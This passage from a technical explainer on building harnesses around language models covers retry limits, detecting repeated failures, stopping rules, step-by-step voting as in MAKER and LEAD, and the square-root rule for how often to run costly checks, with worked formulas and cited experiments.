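| Short Python tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| Image tasks, vision agents | 62% | 70% | 75% | – | 79% |
| Package repair, GPT-5-mini | 29% | 43% | 54% | – | – |
| Package repair, Qwen3-max | 15% | 20% | 26% | – | – |

Package repair was still improving quickly at the third attempt, perhaps because a build can stop at its first error, so each fix may reveal a new one. A limit of two retries would suit the Python tasks but would be too low for package repair if it were still improving.

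Newer coding models can also stall. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that when models repaired code without outside guidance, most of the successful repairs came in the first two of five passes. After that, the models kept making similar changes in the same places. GPT-5.3 Codex recovered the most problems within two passes. More reasoning didn't improve the repairs, and for most models it made them worse.

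Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to this decline for 18 models on HumanEval:

```
E(t) = E0 x e^(-λt)
E(t) = effectiveness of debugging attempt t
E0   = initial effectiveness
λ    = rate of decay
```

For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so each attempt was about 67% less effective than the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, a drop of about 37% per attempt. The curve fitted most, but not all, of the models well.

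A decline like this can happen even if the model isn't getting worse at repairing, because the easier jobs tend to be solved first. Suppose half of the failed jobs have a 60% chance of success on each retry and the other half have a 5% chance. The first retry solves 33% of the jobs. The second solves 21% of those that remain, the third 13% and the fourth 9%. Verma saw diminishing returns with fresh attempts too.

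Experiments with restarting give better evidence that something in the prompt is also holding the model back. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but cleared the history partway through and started again from the original problem. When they restarted after effectiveness had fallen by 80%, all nine models they tested did better than with continuous repair, by 0.4 to 9.1 points. Restarting earlier, after a 50% fall, helped seven of the nine and raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3%. They chose the restart times using the same benchmark, so these gains may be somewhat optimistic. They also didn't test six fresh attempts, which might have done better still.

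### Detecting repetition and clearing the prompt

A harness can easily detect when a model repeats a rejected output. When comparing outputs, it should ignore differences that don't matter, such as spacing or field order. If the checker is deterministic, the harness doesn't need to run it on a repeat.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that recording a failed tool call and its error message made six small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) more likely to write the same call again. Their estimated probability of choosing it from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Changing the wording or detail of the message hardly mattered, though quoting the failed call in it made repetition slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed about three-quarters of the effect.

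Gumaan then let a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model work through 24 tasks at temperature 0:

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted the failure from the prompt | 80% | 33% |
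| Kept both but blocked the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure caused the most repetition because the same prompt at temperature 0 nearly always gives the same output. A fresh attempt therefore needs a higher temperature or a changed prompt. Preventing repetition didn't increase the number of tasks solved, probably because such a small model had many other problems. A repeated output is still a good reason to change the method, but stopping the repetition may not solve the task.

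*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) also recommends clearing the failed attempt from the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, 81.2% of tasks succeeded within three attempts, whereas independent attempts with equal chances of success would have given 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the prompt, which in Yang's model make errors at each step an estimated 7.1 times as likely. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a gap, as Devstral-2's results showed, so the gap is weak evidence for clearing failed attempts.

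### Deciding whether another attempt is worth it

The retry budget is the simplest stopping rule, but a fixed limit can stop work that would have succeeded, as UCAgent's run with 67 failures suggests. In principle, the harness should compare the expected benefit of an attempt with its cost:

```
a = chance that the next output is correct and passes
w = chance that the next output is wrong and passes

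retry if   a x (benefit of a correct output)
           > (cost of an attempt) + w x (harm from a hidden error)
```

In the earlier example of a very hard step with an imperfect checker, a was 5% and w was 19%. Even if attempts were free, another would be worthwhile only if a correct output did at least 3.8 times as much good as a hidden error did harm. It would be better to stop and ask a person.

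When a model acts as the checker, the rejected output may itself be correct. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for this case. If repair fixes a wrong output with probability α and spoils a correct one with probability β, repair is worthwhile only while the chance that the current output is already correct is below

```
α / (α + β)
```

In the shop's conversion, if the judge misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs, about 70% of the rejected outputs are correct. With the chemistry model's rates of fixing and spoiling answers, repair would do more harm than good once more than about 16–21% of rejected outputs were correct, so it would be harmful here. A second independent check helps, because only 23% of the outputs that fail both checks are correct. A schema validator that is almost never wrong doesn't have this problem.

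Wu and colleagues tested their stopping rule on school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using repair prompts they had deliberately made unsuitable. Five forced repairs cut the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. With the stopping rule, the model made 0.72 repairs on average and got 72.2% of answers right, which was not significantly better than making no repairs. With suitable prompts, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the stopping rule reached only 84.5%, so the rule mainly protects against bad repairs. When the judge can barely distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the old output unless the new one gets clearly more votes.

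Stopping an attempt before it finishes is riskier than retrying after a rejection, because the attempt might have succeeded. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower or raise the success rate, depending on how often the replacement runs succeed. For example, suppose half of all runs would fail, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Restarting every flagged run discards the 5% of all runs that were flagged but would have succeeded. The success rate falls by 5 points if the replacements never succeed, and rises by 35 points if 80% of them do.

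In experiments on 19 software problems, restarting after 16 calls raised one model's success by 2.3 points, a gain due entirely to a single failed attempt, and lowered another's by 42.3. The decision to restart should therefore depend on how often a restart succeeds within the remaining budget, as well as on whether the current attempt looks bad.

### What to change when retries keep failing

The pattern of failures often suggests what to change. The responses in this table are a reasonable starting point for the shop, though no experiment has tested them as a set.

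| What the harness sees | What to try next |
|---|---|
| The same output again | Remove the failed output from the prompt and raise the temperature |
| New outputs that break the same rule | State the rule in the original prompt, then try a different model |
| New errors, with fewer records failing each time | Continue with feedback |
| Failures that trace back to a wrong input | Return to the stage that produced the input |
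| A rule that no correct output can meet, or a record that lacks the answer | Hand the case to a person |

Switching models makes sense because Jiang and colleagues found that different models mostly got stuck on different questions. But they didn't test whether a second model could take over when the first got stuck, and a weaker model might use up the budget without making progress.

Returning to an earlier stage helps only if the harness changes something there. If step 8 misread a date and the warranty step keeps failing as a result, rerunning step 8 with the same prompt may produce the same wrong date. The harness needs to give step 8 the evidence of the error, then redo every later step that used the date.

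Some cases need a person because no retry can fix them. For example, someone has to change the schema to accept customers with only one name, and ask the shop what ambiguous dates mean. The harness should give that person the original record, the rejected outputs and the error messages, and keep processing any orders that don't depend on the answer.

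## What happens when every single step becomes its own stage?

The smallest possible stage is a single step. Meyerson and colleagues tried this in November 2025 with a system called MAKER, in which a small language model made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without an error. For each step, MAKER's harness calls the model several times separately and takes a vote on the answers. It sends no error messages back to the model.

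### One move per call

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and it can't go on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from Cognizant, whose lab developed MAKER, notes that reasoning models working through the whole puzzle alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

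Each MAKER call covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The model returns its move and the new position. This is one of the easy steps, with each peg listed from bottom to top:

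```
previous move   disk 2, from peg 2 to peg 1
position        peg 0: 6 5 4 1
                peg 1: 17 16 7 2
                peg 2: 20 19 18 15 14 13 12 11 10 9 8 3

move            disk 1, from peg 0 to peg 1
new position    peg 0: 6 5 4
                peg 1: 17 16 7 2 1
                peg 2: 20 19 18 15 14 13 12 11 10 9 8 3
```

The next call receives only the latest move and the new position, without any earlier reasoning or older moves. Writing out the position gives the model one more thing to get wrong, but the next call can't work without it.

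### Voting instead of checking

For each step, the harness keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. With k = 3, a step is settled if the first three answers are identical. If one of the first four answers differs, the count is 3 to 1, so the voting continues.

Voting compares outputs with each other rather than with a rule or test, as a checker does. It can therefore work where no test exists, but only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose the shop's model reads 03/04/2025 correctly, as 3 April, in 30% of attempts and as 4 March in the other 70%. With k = 3, voting picks the correct date only 7% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Retrying up to ten times with a perfect checker would produce the correct date 97% of the time.

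Meyerson and colleagues derive formulas for success and cost, assuming that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a single step:

```
n = number of steps in the task
m = number of steps per call
p = chance that the model gets one step right (above 0.5)
k = lead needed to win the vote
c = cost of generating one step

right answer wins a vote    1 / [1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k]
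whole task is right         (the line above)^(n/m)
cost of the whole task      about c*n*k / [p^(m-1) x (2p - 1)]
```

The first formula follows from a symmetry. If a sequence of votes on a single step ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. At 99% accuracy and k = 3, the odds are 99^3, or about 970,000 to 1.

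For the cost, each vote extends the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. This table shows a task of one million steps with one step per call and 99% accuracy per step:

| Lead needed (k) | Wrong steps expected in a million | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | almost 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 102 | almost 0% | 2.04 |
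| 3 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Each extra vote of lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a billion steps, requiring a lead of five votes (k = 5) would give a 90% chance of a perfect run.

In the shop's 20-step conversion, with 95% accuracy per step, voting with k = 3 succeeds 99.7% of the time and takes about 67 calls. A perfect checker with up to three attempts per step does equally well with 21 calls. Voting is therefore an inefficient substitute for a good checker, but it can still beat a poor one. The checker that missed one error in five got only 81% of conversions right.

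### Why longer calls cost more in this model

If a call covers m steps, its answer is entirely right with probability p^m. The formula allows for one rival, an answer with a single mistake, and treats all other answers as useless because they never match anything. It then takes 1/p^(m−1) calls on average to get one useful vote, which is why the cost rises exponentially with m. This table shows how many times as much the whole task costs as with one step per call, for a fixed k:

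| Steps per call | 95% accuracy per step | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 160 | 2.7 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | over 10^22 | 23,000 | 2.7 |

Cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, but slowly at first if the model is accurate. At 99% accuracy per step, making ten steps per call costs only 9% more than making one.

Part of this penalty arises because whole answers must match. If the harness counted votes on each step separately, a ten-step answer with its first mistake at step 8 would still provide seven useful votes. Restarting a whole task causes the same exponential growth in work, even with a perfect checker.

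The formula also assumes that a call has no fixed cost, but every call has to process the rules and the strategy again. If that cost 20% as much as generating one step, then at 99% accuracy per step, ten steps per call would be cheaper than one (1.12 against 1.20 per step, before multiplying by the number of votes). Finding the best interval therefore requires a cost model that includes fixed costs, which the next section covers.

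The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays the same however long the call is, but experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that it often falls as calls get longer, which would favour short calls. Meyerson and colleagues didn't run the 20-disk puzzle with longer calls, so their experiment doesn't test the predicted exponential rise in cost.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random samples of single moves. Small models without reasoning training made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models. Error rates also stayed stable as the number of disks rose, which the design depends on, since no call gets a longer history in a longer puzzle.

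The researchers then chose a model by the projected cost of finishing the whole puzzle. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate and gpt-4.1-nano the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made an error, because the puzzle needs over a million calls.

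For a 95% chance of a perfect run, the formula gave k = 3 for gpt-4.1-mini, which is the right value for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36% per step. The researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. This shows that errors didn't mostly fall on the same steps, but a sample of that size could easily miss a few unusually hard ones.

The full run got all 1,048,575 moves right. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further round. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have produced a perfect result. It is hard to tell from one run whether the chance of success was really 95%, but a million correct decisions are strong evidence that voting works on steps like these.

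Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Some answers instead moved disk 13 to disk 2's peg, because the model had mistaken the bottom disk on that peg, disk 14, for the top one. These answers disagreed about where disk 13 belonged in the list, which split their votes between two candidates. A short program that checked the puzzle's rules would have rejected both, since disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2.

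### Discarding suspicious answers

Before counting votes, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and the harness makes a fresh attempt. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. The format check requires every disk from 1 to 20 to appear exactly once in the new position, so this schema validator also catches some content errors.

In the preliminary tests, the harness had repaired badly formatted answers, for example by adding a missing bracket. Engineers often do this because it avoids another call to the model. But the researchers noticed that a formatting error often came with confused reasoning, so a repaired answer was more likely to be wrong.

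Very long answers showed similar confusion. At step 539,011, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 and treated disk 2 as free to move. It then found three legal moves, although there should have been only one according to the prompt. It went over the same moves repeatedly, questioned whether it had understood the stacks, and reached the 2,048-token limit in the middle of a wrong answer.

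To measure how answer length affected errors, the researchers allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting. About 0.1% of normal-length answers were wrong, compared with about 10% of those longer than about 700 tokens. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, and k = 3 was the right choice either way.

Red-flagging, or discarding suspicious answers, reduced repeated errors, which voting handles badly. If errors were independent, at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle should have had both of their first two votes wrong. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired the formatting, many more steps did. They didn't run the whole puzzle without red-flagging, so it isn't clear whether the perfect result depended on it.

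Discarding an answer wastes little computation because the answers are so short. If a share v of answers survives, the model has to generate 1/v times as many, so discarding 5% means generating about 5% more.

### What the puzzle leaves out

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from making one, and they note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves. Cognizant also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names planning as the next step for the research. The result is therefore evidence about reliability on a long job with clear instructions, but it provides little evidence about jobs where the model has to decide what to do.

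The steps were also known in advance. In a small additional experiment, gpt-4.1-mini instead split multiplication problems into simpler parts itself, with votes on how to split them, how to solve the parts and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication is very regular. Designers also have other automatic ways to find a decomposition.

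A more practical objection is that a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to test models over many steps, not because anyone needs the solution. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but MAKER still isn't a sensible way to do this kind of work. If the rule for a step is clear enough to write in two sentences, ordinary code can often do the step, as in Microsoft's pipeline. Voting is more useful for steps that need a model's judgement but have a definite answer, such as sorting a customer's complaint into one of several categories.

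Voting also gets harder when a step has many acceptable answers. Two good summaries of the same letter will almost never match word for word, so neither would gain a lead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers are equivalent, but that brings back an imperfect checker, which could group a right answer with a wrong one.

### Steps that the model keeps getting wrong

The most serious problem for MAKER's approach is a step where most of the votes share the same error. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a much shorter puzzle. Equal numbers of red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two groups. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy, and each call made one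 move and wrote out the new position.

This table shows the share of runs that o4-mini completed without an error. The voting column uses k = 3. LEAD, the researchers' own method, also looks several moves ahead.

| Checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, one model completed a million moves of the first puzzle, but another couldn't complete 195 moves of the second, because the errors are distributed differently. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few, it usually made the same mistake, leaving out one red checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add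 an extra blue checker.

More votes can't fix this, because they make the most common answer more likely to win even when it is wrong. Requiring complete agreement doesn't fix it either. With 17 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 so often gave the same wrong answer in all 17 calls that a harness accepting unanimous answers would almost never have finished the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to compare 70 answers per step instead.

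#### Looking further ahead

LEAD first requests several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting from the current position in some calls and from the previous position in others. The harness discards predictions that contradict a move it has already accepted, then takes a vote on the next move only, so it still commits to one step at a time.

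A model can be much more accurate on a step when its call begins a step or two earlier. With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when the call began at that step, 74% when it began one step earlier, and 100% when it began two steps earlier. The step was difficult mainly as a starting point, and giving each step its own call makes every step a starting point. These results are direct evidence that the smallest possible call isn't always the most accurate.

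o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers per colour fell from 76% to zero when LEAD did not combine predictions from the two positions. At that size, LEAD used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 0.46 million for one call per move.

Pushkin and Abbé tested only part of MAKER, because their voting method left out red-flagging. They doubt that red-flagging would catch errors the model makes with consistent confidence. But a row with a missing or extra checker has the wrong length, which a program can detect by counting the cells. MAKER's format check counts disks similarly. Such a check here might have removed most of the wrong votes on the hardest steps, and it would have needed far less computation than looking eight moves ahead.

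There are other ways to reduce shared errors. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical symbols, but they didn't test this. Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompt between votes. Using several models may also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly had trouble with different steps.

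### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting by several models to office work. The system splits a task into small actions, such as extracting the items from an invoice or checking a tax calculation. It then makes five calls for each action, spread across small models from different companies.

The harness converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers with similar lists, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. If the largest group is too small, the harness makes four more calls at a time, up to 13 in total. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group.

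Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The first figure is a calculation, since the error rates, according to their appendix, follow from the binomial formula for the chance that a majority of independent votes are wrong. For 13 votes that are each wrong 5% of the time, however, that formula gives about 1.0 error per million. The reported 3.4 is the manufacturing standard that the system is named after. They don't report how many actions they tested, and confirming a rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 actions without an error.

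The calculation behind the figure also doesn't match the system, which stops voting on most actions after five votes. If four of those five agree on a wrong answer, the harness accepts it. By the same formula, at least four of five votes are wrong about 30 times in a million.

Shared errors matter much more. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different models, and they give an upper bound for the error rate when errors are correlated:

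```
r = correlation between the models' errors        0.08
p = error rate of one model                       0.05
q = error rate of the vote if independent         about 0.000001

error rate of the vote, at most    (1 - r)*q + r*p = 0.004
```

That bound allows up to 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the reported rate, though the true rate could be lower. The bound guarantees 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues state that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, which doesn't follow from their bound.

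An error rate of 0.4% per step would still be useful, raising the success rate of a 20-step task from 36% to 92% if a vote is as reliable as that bound suggests and the steps are independent. But the paper doesn't provide the measurements needed to show that the system achieves even this error rate.

In one of the case studies, five calls split three to two on whether a reported security flaw was critical. The system made four more calls, which brought the vote to six to three, and also prompted a person to review the case. This suggests a good use for disagreement, since a close vote is an easy way to spot a difficult or ambiguous step. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that a step is easy and clear, as GPT-5.2's 17 identical errors show.

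*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) provides better evidence that splitting helps on office work, although its stages were five steps long rather than one. The task was reconciling ledgers, in which some steps depend on much earlier ones. The researchers measured how a single agent's accuracy changed during the task and how much each handoff reduced performance. They used these measurements to predict when a chain of agents, each doing one stage, would overtake one agent doing everything. The chain did better at all three task lengths they tested, as predicted. This result, from one model and one task, supports splitting long work into short stages but doesn't show that the stages should be as short as possible.

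## How far apart should checks be when each check has a cost?

Stages should be longer when checks cost more and shorter when the model makes more mistakes. If a check costs the same however much work it covers, the best stage length is roughly √(c/p) steps, where c is the cost of a check relative to the cost of a step and p is the error rate per step. For a model that gets 5% of steps wrong and a check that costs as much as one step, this gives about four steps. The exact length rarely matters much, but the rule can fail if the checker has to read every step or makes mistakes.

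### The cost of checking every k steps

Zhao and colleagues derive the rule for a harness that makes one model call per step, checks after every k steps, and redoes all k if the check fails. They assume that the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and that the checker is perfect. One check costs as much as c model calls.

```
cost of one attempt at a stage     k + c
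chance that the attempt passes     (1 - ε)^k
average attempts per stage         (1 - ε)^(-k)
number of stages                   n/k
cost of the whole task             T(k) = (n/k) x (k + c) x (1 - ε)^(-k)
```

A longer stage spreads the price of a check over more steps. It is also more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more work. Taking the logarithm of the cost per step turns the product into a sum, which makes the lowest point easy to find:

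```
β = -ln(1 - ε)                     slightly more than ε
ln(T/n) = ln(1 + c/k) + β*k
the slope is zero when             k^2 + c*k = c/β
best k                             [sqrt(c^2 + 4c/β) - c] / 2
```

The curve has a single lowest point, so the best whole-number k is just below or just above it. When c is small compared with k, the term c*k hardly matters, and the best k is about √(c/ε).

The best interval between checks is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so a model with a hundredth of the errors should go about ten times as far between checks. If a check costs as much as one model call, the best interval is 4 steps at an error rate of 4.9%, 9 at 1% and 31 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, checking after every step costs 2.0 model calls per step, while checking every 31 steps costs 1.06. A team that keeps its stages the same length as models improve will spend a growing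 share of its budget on checks that find nothing.

Very cheap checks should still follow every step. Under the formula, checking after every step is better than checking after every two when c is below 2ε/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.11 for the shop's 5% error rate. The schema validator costs far less than a tenth of a model call, so the shop should run it after every step.

### How much the exact interval matters

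This table assumes a long task and uses GPT-6 Astra's error rate of 4.9% on Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic chains:

| Price of a check, in model calls | Best interval | Approximation √(c/ε) | Intervals that cost at most 10% more than the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 steps | 4.5 | 2 to 7 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 4 to 12 |
| 16 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 7 to 18 |

The approximation is poor when each check has a cost of 16, because the interval it gives is more than 50% longer than the best one. Even so, checking every 18 steps costs only 9% more than checking every 12.

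The next table gives the cost of a whole 16-step chain, in model calls:

| Price of a check | Every step | Every 2 | Every 4 | Every 8 | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 53.1 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 44.7 |
| 16 | 286.0 | 159.2 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 71.5 |

When each check takes 16 model calls, one check at the end uses almost the same number of calls overall as two checks eight steps apart. The single check saves 16 calls on each clean run, but a failure loses 16 steps instead of 8. An interval far from the best one uses many more calls. Checking after every step, for example, takes four times as many.

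For short tasks, the formula is only a guide, as a 16-step chain also shows. The best interval in a long task is about 12 steps, but dividing 16 steps this way would leave a four-step stage with its own costly check. The total would be 75.6, more than with an interval of either 8 or 16 steps.

### A rule from mainframe computers

The square-root rule comes from Young's 1974 paper *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, which worked out how often a long computer job should save its progress. A saved state is called a checkpoint, and after a failure the job restarts from the latest one. If saving takes time S and failures occur at random, on average F apart, the best time between saves is about √(2SF). For an IBM mainframe where saving took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, Young calculated that a job should save about every 21 minutes.

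*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) makes the model more exact by allowing for several failures in a row and for failures during a restart. Daly found that the time needed to restart has no effect on the best interval. He also found that the simple rule's interval can be off by a third, but total running time is never more than about 4.4% above the minimum, provided that the job switches to a different rule when saving takes more than about half the average time between failures. For computers too, then, total running time changes little near the best interval.

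Young's formula has a factor of 2 under the square root that √(c/ε) lacks. A crash is obvious at once and comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it wastes half an interval of work. A language model's mistake usually stays hidden until the next check, so the harness has to redo the whole stage. Each failure therefore wastes twice as much work, which makes the best interval about 30% shorter than Young's formula gives.

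Hidden errors also occur in ordinary computing. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied faults such as flipped bits in memory, which have no visible effect until the program uses the damaged data. A checkpoint saved in the meantime also contains the damage. Aupy and colleagues therefore put a check immediately before a save, so that at least that saved state is always correct. When saving takes less time than checking, they allow several saves for each check.

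A harness could do the same, because storing the output of every step costs almost nothing. If the check on a 12-step stage fails, the harness can check the stored output of step 6 to find which half contains the first error, and then divide that half again. At most four extra checks find the faulty step, and the harness keeps everything before it. The search is worthwhile if a check costs less than about one model call, but not if it costs 16 calls, because redoing all 12 steps would be cheaper than one extra check.

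### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on the same 16-step chains, using the error-free checking program described earlier. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls and finalized their predictions before collecting the test data.

| Steps between checks | Attempts per stage, forecast | Attempts per stage, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
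| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

When each check counted as one model call, checking every four steps was forecast to use the equivalent of 24.4 model calls per chain, and the measured total was 24.2 (95% confidence interval 22.3 to 26.3). The tested interval with the lowest total was 4 steps when a check counted as 1 call, 8 steps when it counted as 4 and 16 steps when it counted as 16, as forecast each time. The match at 16 calls is weak evidence, because the forecasts for 8 and 16 steps differed by less than half a percent.

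The researchers then used the theory to choose a method before seeing any results on 100 new chains. The candidates included running without checks, voting, checking every step, rolling back whole stages, and combining step checks with rollback. The method had to get at least 90% of chains right with the fewest model calls. They counted each check as 0.874 model calls, the amount GPT-6 Astra used for its own yes-or-no verdicts. This led them to choose rollback with a check every four steps. Of the methods that met the target on the new chains, it used the fewest model calls, with one failure in 100 and 25.2 model calls, exactly as forecast.

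This is a good result for a theory with so few inputs, but two details don't fit the simple formula. With these numbers, the formula gives a cost of 23.8, and a perfect checker with unlimited retries would never let a chain fail. The forecast must have included something else, perhaps occasional wrong verdicts. They would explain both the extra cost and the failed chain, but this is a guess.

The task was also unusually easy to check. Each step is a multiplication and an addition, and several steps in a row are equivalent to one multiplication and one addition, so ordinary code could combine a whole stage into a single step. The check then needed only the stage's first and last numbers, and it was no harder for 16 steps than for one. The researchers did not count the cost of combining the steps. In the tests with assigned prices, the checking program actually cost almost nothing to run, so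 anyone who had such a program would run it after every step.

#### When error rates vary

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but GPT-6 Astra's rate varied sharply from one number to another. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chance of an error at each step, given correct work so far, stays between a lower and an upper limit, the cost still lies between the values of T(k) for those two limits.

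Suppose a team knows only that its error rate is between 2% and 10%, and each check takes one model call. The best interval is 7 steps at a 2% error rate and 3 steps at 10%. Checking every 4 steps uses about 3% more calls than the best interval at 2% and 4% more at 10%, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

A step known to fail much more often than the others should be its own stage. If step 7 of a 12-step stage fails half the time, the harness has to run the other 11 steps about twice as often as it would if step 7 always succeeded. With checks just before and just after step 7, the harness repeats only that step when it fails. Equal intervals are still a sensible default when a team doesn't know where the errors occur.

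### When the checker has to read every step

Many checks take longer when there is more to check. A second model reviewing a contract has to read every clause, and a test suite usually grows with the program. Suppose a check costs v model calls for each step it covers:

```
cost of a check          v*k
cost per step            (1 + v) x (1 - ε)^(-k)
```

Checking now uses the same resources per step at any interval, so checking less often saves nothing. Longer stages still fail more often, so the best interval is one step.

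Most real checks have a fixed part as well, such as the instructions that a reviewing model has to read each time. Zhao and colleagues show that the original formula still works for such a check if c is replaced by a smaller number:

```
cost of a check          v + w*k
use in the formula       c = v / (1 + w)
```

For example, suppose the fixed part of a check takes one model call and each step in the stage adds half a call. Then c is 0.67, and the best interval at an error rate of 4.9% falls from 4.0 steps to 3.3. The part that grows with the stage adds calls to the whole task but changes the interval only a little. A team should therefore find out how much of a check's cost is fixed before lengthening its stages.

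#### Combining cheap and expensive checks

A workflow can use different checkers at different points. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps, an error rate of 5% and two kinds of check. One takes 0.2 model calls, misses 1% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. The other is perfect but takes 2 model calls.

| Method | Model calls per step |
|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
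| Two cheap checks after every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check after every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The combination takes the least work, and its final result is always correct, while two imperfect checks alone leave a small chance of an error. The imperfect check, which takes less work, removes almost all the errors early, so the perfect check rarely fails and can come later. For the shop, this suggests running the schema validator after every step and leaving a slow comparison with the old system's accounts until the end of a longer stage.

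### Adding a fixed cost to the voting model

The cost formula behind MAKER, which favours one step per call, leaves out the fixed cost of a call. Adding it gives a curve of exactly the same shape as T(k). This derivation comes from neither paper, but it takes only a few lines:

```
m = steps per call
p = chance that one step is right, 1 - ε
h = fixed cost of a call, relative to generating one step
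L = lead needed to win the vote

cost of one call         m + h
calls per vote           L / [p^(m-1) x (2p - 1)]
number of votes          n/m

total cost = [L*p / (2p - 1)] x (n/m) x (m + h) x (1 - ε)^(-m)
```

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on m. The rest is T(k) with k replaced by m and the cost of a check replaced by the fixed cost h. The same formula therefore gives the best number of steps per call.

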